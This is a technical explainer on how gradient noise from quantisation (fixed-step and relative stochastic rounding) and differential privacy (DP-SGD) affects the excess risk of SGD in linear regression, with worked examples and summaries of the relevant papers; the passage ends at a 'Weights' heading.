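# How gradient noise from quantisation and differential privacy affects the generalisation of SGD in linear models

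## What are SGD, quantisation noise and privacy noise in a linear model?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. At each step it draws a small sample of the training data, computes the gradient (how the model's error on that sample changes as each parameter changes) and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient is noisy because a small sample never matches the whole population. Two common practices add more noise. Quantisation represents numbers with few bits, which saves memory, energy and communication between machines but introduces rounding errors. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of privacy for the people whose records are in the training data, and the usual way to obtain it is to add random noise to every step.

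Noise that comes from rounding or from a privacy mechanism, rather than from sampling data, is called injected noise. The concern is how it affects generalisation, meaning accuracy on data that the model did not train on. Theorists can very nearly compute this effect from first principles for linear regression, though nobody can for deep neural networks. They have asked how the noise enters the variance of the learned predictor, how its effect scales with the number of examples in each step, and how much it reduces accuracy.

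### Linear regression and excess risk

A linear model predicts a number y from a list x of d features by a weighted sum, ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Training means choosing the weights w. The quantity to minimise is the expected squared error on a fresh example from the population, with a factor ½ that tidies the derivative:

L(w) = ½ E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²]

The usual assumption is that y = ⟨w⋆, x⟩ + ξ, where w⋆ is the best weight vector and the label noise ξ is independent of x, with mean zero and variance σ². Even the best predictor then has an error of σ²/2. Training can change only the excess risk, L(w) − L(w⋆).

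The excess risk has a simple form. The prediction error under weights w is ξ − ⟨w − w⋆, x⟩. Square it and average, and the cross term vanishes because ξ has mean zero, which leaves

L(w) − L(w⋆) = ½ (w − w⋆)ᵀ H (w − w⋆) = ½ Σ λ_i e_i²

Here H = E[xxᵀ] is the feature covariance (for features with mean zero). Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space, its eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared size of the data along direction i, and e_i is the error of the weights along that direction. Suppose the data have two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the weights are off by 0.1 in both. The error adds 0.005 to the excess risk along the first direction and 0.00005 along the second. Because the same error adds more risk where the data vary more, much of the theory of gradient noise is about which directions the noise affects.

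### Batches, passes and iterates

Nobody can evaluate the expectation in L directly, because it runs over the whole population. Mini-batch SGD replaces it with an average over a batch of B examples. One step with step size η is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ,  where gₜ = (1/B) Σ xᵢ(⟨wₜ, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)

and the sum runs over the batch. After K steps training stops. In one-pass SGD each training example appears in exactly one batch, so n = BK. This is convenient for proofs. A fresh batch is independent of the current weights, so gₜ is on average equal to the true gradient H(wₜ − w⋆). On a second pass that no longer holds, since the weights already depend on the examples.

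The output of SGD is commonly either the last iterate, w_K, or the averaged iterate, which is the mean of the weights over the run. Averaging cancels much of the step-to-step fluctuation. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the averaged iterate. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (Bombari, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the last iterate. Its privacy guarantee covers only the final weights, so it would not hold if someone also published the intermediate weights.

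The excess risk of SGD splits into bias and variance. Bias is the part left over from the error in the starting weights. If every gradient were exact, each step would multiply the error along direction i by (1 − ηλ_i). After K = 100 steps with η = 0.1, less than 0.003% of the starting error would remain along a direction with eigenvalue 1, but about 90% would remain along one with eigenvalue 0.01. Variance is the part that comes from random fluctuation in the gradients. Label noise contributes to this fluctuation, but Zou and colleagues show that some variance remains even with perfect labels, because the features in each batch are drawn at random.

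Training hardly moves the weights along directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(ηK), so many bounds use the number of eigenvalues above 1/(ηK) as an "effective dimension". Other papers use the same name for the trace of H (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by its largest eigenvalue. The two can differ widely. If H has one eigenvalue of 1 and 999 of 0.05, and the threshold 1/(ηK) is 0.1, the count is 1 and the trace ratio is about 51.

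Gradient noise can also vary in strength by direction, which its covariance matrix C describes. At the best weights w⋆, the gradient from one example is −ξx, so label noise produces a gradient covariance of σ²H, or σ²H/B after averaging over a batch of size B. This structured noise is stronger in directions where the data vary more. Isotropic noise has C = s²I, so its variance is s² in every direction, regardless of how much the data vary there.

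### Rounding at random

Suppose a number format can hold only whole numbers and the number to store is 0.3. Rounding to nearest always gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The average result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the original number, so the error has mean zero. Its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In general, when the gap between neighbouring values is Δ and the number lies a fraction p of the way across it, the variance is Δ²p(1 − p), which is at most Δ²/4.

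Stochastic rounding helps most in long sums. If 1,000 copies of 0.3 are each rounded to the nearest integer and then added, the total is 0. With stochastic rounding, the total is about 300, with a standard deviation of about 15. *Stochastic rounding* (Croci, Fasi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "stagnation" for the failure of ordinary rounding, in which a sequence of tiny updates to a comparatively large number is lost. SGD consists of such updates. However, stochastic rounding has a larger worst-case error, since a single error can be almost the whole gap between adjacent representable numbers, while rounding to nearest is never off by more than half the gap.

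Croci and colleagues trace stochastic rounding to a one-paragraph abstract that George Forsythe wrote in 1949 about accumulated errors in solving differential equations. It came into deep learning much later. In *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015), Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues trained deep networks with 16-bit fixed-point numbers and stochastic rounding, and lost little or no classification accuracy.

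The size of the rounding error depends on the format. Integer and other fixed-point formats space their values evenly. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between values widen as the numbers grow. In bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in machine learning, the gap is about 0.0078 just above 1, 0.5 near 100 and about 0.00006 near 0.01. A fixed-point format with a step of 0.0078 is far more accurate than bfloat16 near 100, though it needs 12,800 steps to cover the range from 0 to 100. It is much less accurate near 0.01, which it must store as roughly 0.008 or 0.016.

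Theory replaces these formats with two idealised types of error. Zhang, Su and Zou (2026), in *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, define both:

- **Fixed-step rounding**, which they call additive quantisation, has an error variance that does not depend on the value and is equal in every coordinate. It stands for integer formats.
- **Relative rounding**, their multiplicative quantisation, has an error covariance proportional to xxᵀ, where x is the vector to be rounded, so the error grows in step with the value. It stands for floating-point formats.

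Neither model describes hardware exactly. On a real fixed grid, the error variance depends on where a number falls between grid points, and is zero for a number on the grid. The relative model is the larger simplification because its covariance, proportional to xxᵀ, makes the whole error vector a random multiple of x. A chip that rounds each coordinate independently would also produce errors in other directions.

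Rounding can also occur at several points in one SGD step. Zhang and colleagues study five: the features, the labels, the weights, the predictions and the residuals (label minus prediction) used to compute the gradient. In distributed training, it also makes sense to round the gradient itself, because machines spend much of their time sending gradients to one another. QSGD (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early scheme with a convergence proof, addresses this problem by rounding each coordinate stochastically to one of several evenly spaced fractions of the gradient's length. At one setting, this takes about 2.8 bits per coordinate instead of 32 and at most doubles the variance bound on the gradient. Alistarh and colleagues credit an earlier system, Buckwild!, with the first convergence guarantees for low-precision SGD. QSGD's contribution, which later work kept, was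 to treat rounding as one more independent source of variance, so that standard results on noisy SGD apply directly.

### Privacy as insensitivity to one record

An algorithm is differentially private if its output has nearly the same probability distribution on any two datasets that are identical except that one person's record is replaced by another's. If such an algorithm trains a model on 10,000 patient records, someone who sees the model can learn little about any one record, even if they hold the other 9,999. The algorithm has to be random, because a deterministic one whose output differed at all between two such datasets would reveal which of them it had run on.

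The most familiar definition measures "nearly the same" with two parameters, ε and δ. It requires that, for every set of possible outputs, the probability on one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability on the other, plus δ. Theory for linear regression often uses a definition with a single parameter, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. In the convention of Bombari and colleagues, an algorithm satisfies "ρ²/2 zero-concentrated differential privacy" if, for every order α > 1, the Rényi divergence between its two output distributions (a measure of how far apart they are) is at most αρ²/2, so a smaller ρ means stronger privacy.

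If changing one record can move a quantity by at most Δ, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to it, then ρ = Δ/ν. So ρ is the largest distance, in standard deviations, between the means of the output distributions before and after the change. For a fixed Δ, the noise variance must grow as 1/ρ². An adversary who starts from even odds and sees one output can identify which of the two datasets was used at most 52% of the time when ρ = 0.1, 69% when ρ = 1 and 93% when ρ = 3, so ρ = 3 gives little protection.

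A guarantee at level ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any δ > 0, with ε = ρ²/2 + ρ√(2 ln(1/δ)). For example, ρ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give an ε of about 5.3.

### One step of DP-SGD

Differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, applies this recipe to the gradient. The difficulty with squared loss is that one odd example can have a gradient of any size, so there is no bound Δ to calibrate the noise against. Clipping creates one. A step with clipping threshold R and noise multiplier z goes as follows:

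1. Compute the gradient of each of the B examples separately.
2. Clip: if an example's gradient is longer than R, scale it down to length R; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation zR to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by B and use the result as gₜ in the ordinary SGD update.

For example, let R = 1, z = 1 and B = 2, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it is unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.4), and the noise added to each coordinate has standard deviation 1. After division by 2, the step uses (0.45, 0.2) plus noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. That standard deviation exceeds both coordinates of the averaged gradient, which is one reason DP-SGD uses larger batches.

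The privacy noise in the averaged gradient therefore has covariance C = s²I with s = zR/B. Unlike label noise, it is isotropic, so it is equally strong in every direction, including those where the data barely vary. Clipping also changes the average gradient when many per-example gradients have norms above R.

Replacing one record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 2R, so the step has ρ = 2R/(zR) = 2/z. Some papers instead compare a dataset with one in which a record's gradient is set to zero. The sum then changes by at most R, and the same noise gives ρ = 1/z. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) sets out both conventions, and comparisons across papers need to account for the factor of two. It also explains that one-pass training is attractive here because each record enters only one step, so the value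 of ρ for a single step holds for the entire run. With several passes the squares of ρ add up, so four passes at the same noise level double ρ.

Under the replacement convention, one pass with a target of ρ = 1 requires z = 2. With R = 1 and B = 100, the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient then has standard deviation 0.02. This is small on each coordinate, but in 1,000 dimensions the noise vector has a typical length of 0.63, while the averaged clipped gradient has length at most 1.

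Pillutla and colleagues credit the first differentially private gradient descent to *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013). The four-step form above is essentially the one in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which made it practical for neural networks, largely by bounding the privacy loss over many steps more tightly. For 10,000 steps on random batches of 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, its method gives a guarantee of ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run.

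Notation varies between papers. Zou et al. and Zhang et al. write the step size η as γ, while Bombari et al. use γ for the ratio d/n. Abadi et al. use σ for the noise multiplier z, not for label noise. Bun and Steinke's ρ equals ρ²/2, where the second ρ follows the convention above.

### Why study linear models?

The attraction is that the loss is quadratic, which makes its gradient a linear function of the weights. Let ζₜ be the noise in the gradient at step t, from whatever source, measured along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The error of the weights along that direction then follows

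eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) eₜ − η ζₜ

The multiplier (1 − ηλ) is the same at every step, regardless of the weights. The noise added at each step shrinks by this factor at every later step, so we can calculate how much it contributes to the final error. In a neural network, the multiplier isn't fixed because the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move.

Zhang and colleagues describe the linear model as an established testbed for isolating the effects of learning rate and batch size, and Zou and colleagues point out that many effects seen in large networks also appear in high-dimensional linear models. This is a reason to expect lessons from linear models to carry over to large networks, but it doesn't prove that they do. Even in linear regression, the gradient is no longer linear in the weights once it is clipped, so analysing DP-SGD requires either a threshold so high that clipping almost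 never happens or different mathematical tools.

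## How does noise added to a gradient become prediction error?

The answer follows from the recursion for the error e of the weights along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) eₜ − η ζₜ

We assume for now that the gradient noise ζₜ has mean zero and variance c, and is independent of the weights and of the noise at other steps. Gaussian privacy noise meets these conditions. Noise from sampling data or from rounding depends on the current weights, so the analysis needs corrections in those cases. For isotropic noise, c = s² in every direction. For label noise at batch size 1, c = σ²λ.

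### The last iterate

Applying the recursion K times gives

e_K = (1 − ηλ)^K e₀ − η [ζ_{K−1} + (1 − ηλ) ζ_{K−2} + (1 − ηλ)² ζ_{K−3} + …]

The term with e₀ is the bias. The bracket holds the noise, with older noise counting for less: after 1/(ηλ) steps, a given disturbance has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. Because the ζ's are independent, their variances add up in a geometric series:

Var(e_K) = η²c · [1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2K)] / [1 − (1 − ηλ)²]

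As K grows, the numerator's bracket tends to 1. For small ηλ the denominator is about 2ηλ, so the variance settles at about ηc/(2λ). A squared error in this direction adds to the excess risk with weight λ/2, so the contribution is

½ λ × ηc/(2λ) = ηc/4

Noise builds up more in directions with small eigenvalues, because the gradient there does little to correct it, but errors in those directions also affect prediction less. These two effects cancel, so a direction's contribution to the excess risk does not depend on its eigenvalue. Summed over directions, the excess risk of the last iterate is about η Tr(C)/4, or ηs²d/4 for isotropic noise. It depends on the total variance of the noise but not on how that variance is spread over directions. Further training does not reduce it, so lowering it requires a smaller step size or less noise.

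Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, proved that this scaling is right for Gaussian features. They analysed private SGD without the clipping step and found upper and lower bounds that both grow as ηs²d, plus a label-noise term that grows as ησ²Tr(H). In their simulations, the final error rose in direct proportion to the dimension d. It hardly changed with the effective dimension in the sense of Tr(H)/λ_max. A dataset with 128 features that mostly vary along a few directions therefore still pays for all 128. (The same paper shows that noise correlated over time can avoid much of this.)

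### The averaged iterate

Averaging changes the answer, and the proof takes only a few lines. Add up the recursion over t = 0, …, K − 1. Most terms on the left cancel, which leaves

e_K − e₀ = −ηλ Σ eₜ − η Σ ζₜ

Solving for the average error ē = (1/K) Σ eₜ gives

ē = (e₀ − e_K)/(ηλK) − (1/(λK)) Σ ζₜ

When ηλK is large, the first term is small. The second is the average of K independent noises divided by λ, so its variance is c/(λ²K). Multiplying by λ/2 gives an excess risk of c/(2λK) for this direction. The sum over all directions is the general law for the averaged iterate:

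**excess risk from noise ≈ Tr(C H⁻¹) / (2K)**

For the averaged iterate, each unit of gradient noise variance in a direction with eigenvalue λ adds 1/(2λK) to the prediction error. Unlike for the last iterate, this added error falls as 1/K and does not depend on the step size.

Label noise has C = σ²H, so the law gives σ²d/(2K), with each direction contributing σ²/(2K). This is the classical baseline for SGD with no injected noise. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, proved a bound for constant step sizes whose variance part approaches σ²d/(2K) as the step size shrinks. At a quarter of the largest step size they allow, the variance part is four times σ²d/(2K). Their bound was an advance because it does not contain the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is often close to zero in high-dimensional data. Défossez and Bach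 (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, derived the leading terms exactly and noted that σ²d matches the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be.

Bach and Moulines also explain why averaging works. With a constant step size, the weights never stop moving, but their distribution becomes stationary, and their average converges to the mean of that distribution. For squared loss this mean is exactly w⋆, because the gradient is linear in the weights. For other losses the mean typically differs from w⋆ by an amount of order η², so averaging removes the fluctuation but leaves an error that more training cannot remove.

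Averaging slows the decay of the error due to the starting point, which is the term e₀/(ηλK). This error shrinks exponentially in the last iterate but only as 1/K in the average, because the average includes the early iterates. Practitioners therefore often average only the later part of the run.

### Structured and isotropic noise

For isotropic noise, C = s²I and the law becomes

s² (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d) / (2K)

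The weakest directions dominate this sum. The table shows an example with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, a step size of η = 0.1 and K = 100,000 steps at batch size 1. The label noise has σ² = 1 and the isotropic noise has s² = 0.01. For comparison, the last row has structured noise with the same total variance as the isotropic noise.

| Noise | Total variance Tr(C) | Excess risk of averaged iterate | Excess risk of last iterate |
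|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 1.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Isotropic noise | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Structured noise, same total | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The label noise has 50 times the total variance of the isotropic noise but adds only twice as much prediction error to the averaged iterate. About 99% of the error from the isotropic noise comes from the direction with eigenvalue 0.01. If the same total variance were distributed in proportion to H, it would add one twenty-fifth as much error. The last iterate's error does not depend on how the variance is distributed across directions.

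In general, isotropic noise adds Tr(H)·Tr(H⁻¹)/d² times as much prediction error to the averaged iterate as structured noise of equal total variance. This factor is the arithmetic mean of H's eigenvalues divided by their harmonic mean. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal, and it grows without limit as the smallest one approaches zero.

Where injected noise enters the computation largely determines whether it is structured. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, fixed-step rounding of a prediction or residual happens before multiplication by the features x. The rounding error therefore reaches the gradient as a random number times x, as label noise does, and their bound adds the error's variance to σ². Gaussian privacy noise enters after that multiplication, so the features do not shape it.

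The privacy case has its own limit theorem. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent*, studied local privacy, in which each person adds noise to their own gradient before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server. They assumed that no gradient is longer than R and let the step size shrink slowly over time. In the notation used here, they proved that √K times the error of the averaged weights tends to a normal distribution with covariance

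H⁻¹ (S + (4R²/ρ²) I) H⁻¹

where S is the ordinary gradient covariance at the best weights. They call the extra multiple of the identity the "cost of privacy". To convert the limit into excess risk, multiply the covariance by H, take half the trace and divide by K. The privacy part is then (4R²/ρ²)·Tr(H⁻¹)/(2K), which is the general law with s² = 4R²/ρ². With R = 1, ρ = 1 and the two eigenvalues above, it comes to 0.002 after 100,000 steps, or 200 times the cost of the label noise. *Locally Private Inference for Riemannian Stochastic Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of result to parameters on curved spaces. There too, privacy noise with mean zero widens the limiting distribution but does not move its centre.

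### The eigenvalue cut-off

The general law cannot hold in directions where the data hardly vary. As λ tends to zero, c/(2λK) tends to infinity, but K noisy steps can move the weights only a limited distance, and weight errors in these directions have almost no effect on predictions.

The law fails there because its derivation assumed that ηλK is large. Suppose instead that it is small, so that the gradient corrects almost nothing during the run. The noise from step t then stays in the weights at nearly its full size, ηζₜ, for the remaining K − t steps. It shifts the average by about ηζₜ(K − t)/K. Squaring and adding these shifts gives a variance of about η²cK/3, because the sum of (K − t)² is about K³/3. The contribution to the excess risk is therefore

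½ λ × η²cK/3 = λη²cK/6

This tends to zero as λ does. One formula replaces the other around λ = 1/(ηK), the threshold that defines one version of the effective dimension.

In the two-direction example the threshold is 0.0001, and both eigenvalues are well above it, so the general law applies. A third direction with eigenvalue 0.000001 would fall below the threshold. Isotropic noise in that direction would add about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the prediction error, whereas the general law would give 0.05, which is 10,000 times the contribution of the other two directions together.

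Isotropic noise adds the most prediction error in directions just above the threshold, with λ near 2/(ηK). Evaluating the exact sum shows that each of these directions adds slightly less than ηs²/10. Averaging helps least in weak directions. It divides the last iterate's error by about ηλK/2 (5,000 for the eigenvalue of 1 in the example) far above the threshold, but by only 3 far below it.

Zou and colleagues established the cut-off for SGD without injected noise. If k is the number of eigenvalues above 1/(ηK), their variance bound for label noise is proportional to

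σ² (k/K + η²K Σ λ_i²)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues below the threshold. The recursion gives the same two pieces when c = σ²λ. Their lower bound has the same form, so the dependence on the eigenvalues is correct, although the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of at least 100. Below the threshold, the cost of label noise falls with the square of λ, because the noise itself is weaker there. The cost of isotropic noise falls only in proportion to λ, so a long tail of weak directions matters much more.

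This difference can make longer training harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 directions with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and isotropic noise of only s² = 0.0001. After 100,000 steps, 100 eigenvalues are above the threshold. Label noise adds about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the prediction error, and isotropic noise adds about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. After 400,000 steps, 200 eigenvalues are above the threshold. The error from label noise has halved to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, but the error from isotropic noise has risen to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

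This happens because, when the eigenvalues follow a power law like this one, the prediction error added by isotropic noise is roughly proportional to the number of eigenvalues above the threshold, and that number grows with K. The added error keeps growing until the threshold nears the smallest eigenvalue, which here takes several million steps. It then falls as 1/K, in line with the general law. A smaller step size avoids the problem but increases the bias.

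### How noise from sampling data multiplies injected noise

The noise considered so far does not depend on the weights, but some of the noise in real SGD does. The gradient from one example is xxᵀ(w − w⋆) − ξx, while the true gradient is H(w − w⋆). Their difference includes the term (xxᵀ − H)(w − w⋆), which grows with the error in the weights. Injected noise increases that error, so it also increases the sampling noise at later steps.

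Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*, give a compact way to track this for Gaussian features. Let m_i be the mean squared error of the weights along direction i. With injected noise of variance c_i added to their recursion, the value after one more step at batch size 1 is

(1 − 2ηλ_i + 2η²λ_i²) m_i + η²λ_i (σ² + Σ λ_j m_j) + η²c_i

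The sum Σ λ_j m_j is twice the current excess risk, and it appears beside σ². The prediction error therefore acts as additional label noise, disturbing the gradient in much the same way as a wrong label. This feedback also spreads error between directions, because noise injected along one eigenvector raises the prediction error, which then produces gradient noise along all eigenvectors.

Setting the new value equal to the old one gives the level at which the last iterate settles. When every ηλ_i is small, its excess risk is

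(η/4) Tr(C) / (1 − ηTr(H)/2)

where C combines label noise and injected noise. The numerator is the earlier result. The denominator is the effect of sampling data. If Tr(H) = 10 and η = 0.1, it doubles the damage from every source of noise. At η = 0.2 the expression becomes infinite, and SGD no longer settles at all.

Défossez and Bach proved a related limit for any distribution of the features: the largest step size for which they can guarantee stability is at most 2/Tr(H). Gradient descent with exact gradients can use steps up to 2/λ_max. In 1,000 dimensions with all eigenvalues equal to 1, the limits are 0.002 and 2. For Gaussian features, the variance bound of Zou and colleagues contains a similar but more cautious factor, 1/(1 − 3ηTr(H)). Larger batches weaken the feedback, and according to Meterez and colleagues, the permitted step size rises from about 1/Tr(H) at batch size 1 towards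 1/λ_max for very large batches.

The feedback may also explain why the error in simulations by Choquette-Choo and colleagues grew roughly as η^1.27, whereas the formula ηs²d/4 predicts an error proportional to η. A factor of 1/(1 − ηTr(H)/2) would make the error grow faster than η.

Feedback affects the averaged iterate less. Sampling noise still has mean zero at each step, whatever the current weights, so the summation argument holds with this noise included in ζₜ. For Gaussian features, this noise adds (d + 1)/K times the last iterate's excess risk to the averaged iterate's excess risk. In the two-direction example, feedback and the other terms that the approximation left out raise the error that isotropic noise causes in the last iterate from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, but add only about 0.3% to the averaged iterate's error.

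### A general theorem that covers rounding

Rounding noise depends on the weights in a less convenient way, because the size of the error depends on the number to be rounded. Philippenko and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Compressed and distributed least-squares regression*, proved a version of the general law that allows for this. They write the gradient noise as a random function of the weight error w − w⋆, with mean zero and a fresh independent draw at each step. They then split it into the noise that remains when the weights are exactly right and the change in the noise when the weights are wrong. (They call these "additive" and "multiplicative" noise, but the terms have nothing to do with the two types of rounding.)

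In their results, C is the covariance of the noise at the best weights. For a rounded gradient, it is the covariance of the rounded version of −ξx, so it combines label noise and rounding error. For step sizes that shrink as a power of the step number, their central limit theorem shows that √K times the error of the averaged weights tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹. This again corresponds to an excess risk of Tr(CH⁻¹)/(2K).

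Proofs of such results usually assume that the noise changes smoothly with the weights, meaning that if two weight vectors are a distance r apart, the expected squared difference between their noises is at most a constant times r². Stochastic rounding violates this assumption. The simplest version of QSGD randomly rounds each coordinate either to zero or to plus or minus the length of the whole vector. It leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged. For the nearby vector (1, 0.01), the second coordinate becomes about 1 with probability of about 0.01 and otherwise 0. The squared distance between the two inputs is 0.0001, but the expected squared difference between the outputs is about 0.01, or 100 times as much. If the second coordinate is 0.001 instead, the ratio is about 1,000, and it keeps growing as the coordinate shrinks, so no constant is large enough.

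Philippenko and Dieuleveut replace the usual condition with a weaker, Hölder-type one. Let r = √((w − w⋆)ᵀH(w − w⋆)) be the size of the weight error. They assume that the expected squared change in the noise between w⋆ and w is at most M₁r + 3M₂r², for some constants M₁ and M₂. The new term, M₁r, allows the noise to approach its value at w⋆ more slowly as the weights approach w⋆. They also require the noise at w⋆ to have a mean squared length of at most A, and they separately limit how fast the noise can grow far from w⋆.

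With a constant step size that satisfies η(Tr(H) + 2M₂) ≤ ½, the expected excess risk of the averaged iterate is then at most

(1/2K) [ b + √Tr(CH⁻¹) + (10Aη)^(1/4) √(M₁/μ) + (30Aη)^(1/2) √(M₂/μ) ]²

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H and b accounts for the starting error. The second term in the bracket is the general law. The last two are the price of noise that depends on the weights, and they vanish as η becomes small. Philippenko and Dieuleveut therefore recommend choosing the step size according to the length of the run, with η = K^(−2/5) as the best rate in their analysis.

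A better bound holds when the change in the noise is linear in the weight error, as it is for ordinary data sampling. A 1/K rate that does not depend on μ is then possible exactly when C is at most a constant multiple of H. Label noise satisfies this condition with the constant σ². Isotropic noise needs the constant s²/μ, so its bound still depends on the smallest eigenvalue, μ.

Neither bound has an eigenvalue cut-off, so if μ is nearly zero, Tr(CH⁻¹) can be enormous even though a finite run could never produce that much error. The bound from Zou and colleagues has the cut-off, but it measures noise by the smallest multiple of H that bounds the noise covariance from above, which suits isotropic noise poorly. The one-direction recursion avoids both problems for noise that does not depend on the weights.

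One of Philippenko and Dieuleveut's simulations shows why the cut-off matters. It ran for 10 million steps on 100-dimensional data with eigenvalues 1/i⁴, so the smallest was 10⁻⁸. When the eigenvectors did not line up with the coordinates, the excess risk stopped falling after a while and then rose for nearly all of their gradient compression methods. They attribute the rise to noise that accumulates in directions of weak curvature. This is consistent with their step size of about 0.042, which left only 25 of the 100 eigenvalues above the cut-off 1/(ηK) even at the end of the run.

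Reducing the step size to K^(−2/5), or about 0.0016, lowered the final excess risk by a factor of about 100. For purely isotropic noise and these eigenvalues, the recursion predicts a factor of about 60, which is reasonably close given that the compression noise was only partly isotropic. With eigenvalues of 1/i instead, so that the smallest was 0.01, every method reached the 1/K rate without the smaller step size.

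## How does rounding affect the variance of the predictor?

The effect depends on where in the SGD step the rounding happens. Rounding a prediction or residual acts like a little extra label noise, as does rounding the weights if a full-precision copy is kept. Rounding the features changes the problem that SGD solves, and rounding the gradient after computing it adds noise in directions where the data hardly vary.

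### One step with five roundings

Zhang and colleagues analyse one-pass SGD with a constant step size and an averaged iterate. The five roundings fit into one step as follows:

1. Round each feature vector x, each label y and the current weights w.
2. Compute each prediction from the rounded weights and features, and round it.
3. Subtract the prediction from the rounded label, and round the residual.
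4. Multiply each rounded residual by the rounded features, average over the batch, and add η times the result to the unrounded weights.

Writing Q for a rounding operation, with a subscript for what it rounds, gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/B) Σ Q_x(xᵢ) · Q_r( Q_y(yᵢ) − Q_a(⟨Q_w(wₜ), Q_x(xᵢ)⟩) )

The subscript a stands for predictions, which Zhang and colleagues call activations, and r stands for residuals, which they call output gradients. Training keeps the unrounded weights wₜ, the "master weights", in full precision and uses the rounded copy only to compute the gradient.

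All five roundings are unbiased and independent of one another. Let δ be the error from rounding a vector v. The formal definitions of the two rounding models are

- fixed-step rounding: E[δδᵀ | v] = qI
- relative rounding: E[δδᵀ | v] = q vvᵀ

The error level q is a variance, so at q = 0.01 a fixed-step error is typically 0.1 units, whatever the size of the number, and a relative error is typically 10% of the number. Zhang and colleagues write q as ε, but this report uses ε for the privacy parameter.

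Now let x̃ be a rounded feature vector and let e be the distance of the weights from the best weights for the rounded data. At batch size 1, the update becomes

eₜ₊₁ = (I − η x̃x̃ᵀ) eₜ + η x̃ (ξ̃ + δ_r − δ_a − x̃ᵀδ_w)

where ξ̃ is the residual that remains at those best weights, including any error from rounding the label. Everything in the second bracket is a single number, and the update multiplies that number by x̃. Noise of this form is structured. The features themselves appear outside the bracket as well, so rounding them does more than add noise.

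Zhang and colleagues bound the excess risk by twice a variance, plus twice a bias, plus an approximation error. Rounding the weights, predictions and residuals does not change the bias, because their errors average to zero. The approximation error comes only from rounding the features. For fixed-step rounding, the variance bound is

variance ≤ (σ²_eff + start-up term) / (1 − ηα Tr(H̃)) × (k/K + η²K Σ λ̃_i²)

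with σ²_eff = (σ² + q_a + q_r)/B + α q_w Tr(H̃)

Here H̃ is the covariance of the rounded features, λ̃_i are its eigenvalues, k is the number of eigenvalues above 1/(ηK), and the sum is over the rest. The constant α measures how heavy the tails of the features are, and is 3 for Gaussian features. The start-up term accounts for the sampling noise that the initial error causes. Apart from the modified σ² and H, the bound has the same form as that of Zou and colleagues for SGD without rounding, and it reduces to theirs when every q is zero.

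These results give only upper bounds on excess risk. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes them as the first such bounds for low-precision training and adds the first lower bounds.

### Residuals, predictions and labels

If the algorithm rounds only the residual, on a fixed grid and at batch size 1, rounding adds q_r to σ². The excess risk of the averaged iterate then rises from σ²d/(2K) to (σ² + q_r)d/(2K), no matter how small the smallest eigenvalue of H is.

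Rounding usually increases the variance of the predictor only slightly. When values are spread evenly between the points of a grid with spacing Δ, stochastic rounding has an average error variance of Δ²/6. Rounding residuals to multiples of 0.5 therefore adds about 0.04 to σ². If σ² = 1, the variance of the predictor rises by about 4%. Fixed-step rounding of predictions or labels has the same effect.

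With relative rounding, the error grows with the number being rounded. Near the best weights, a residual is mostly label noise, so rounding it multiplies σ² by about 1 + q_r. A prediction can be large even when it is exactly right, so rounding it adds noise of about q_a times the mean squared prediction. If predictions have a typical size of 10 and labels are typically off by 1, a 10% error in each prediction doubles the effective label noise variance, while a 10% error in each residual raises it by 1%. In the bound, fixed-step errors in predictions and residuals average out over a batch, but relative errors do not.

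### Weights

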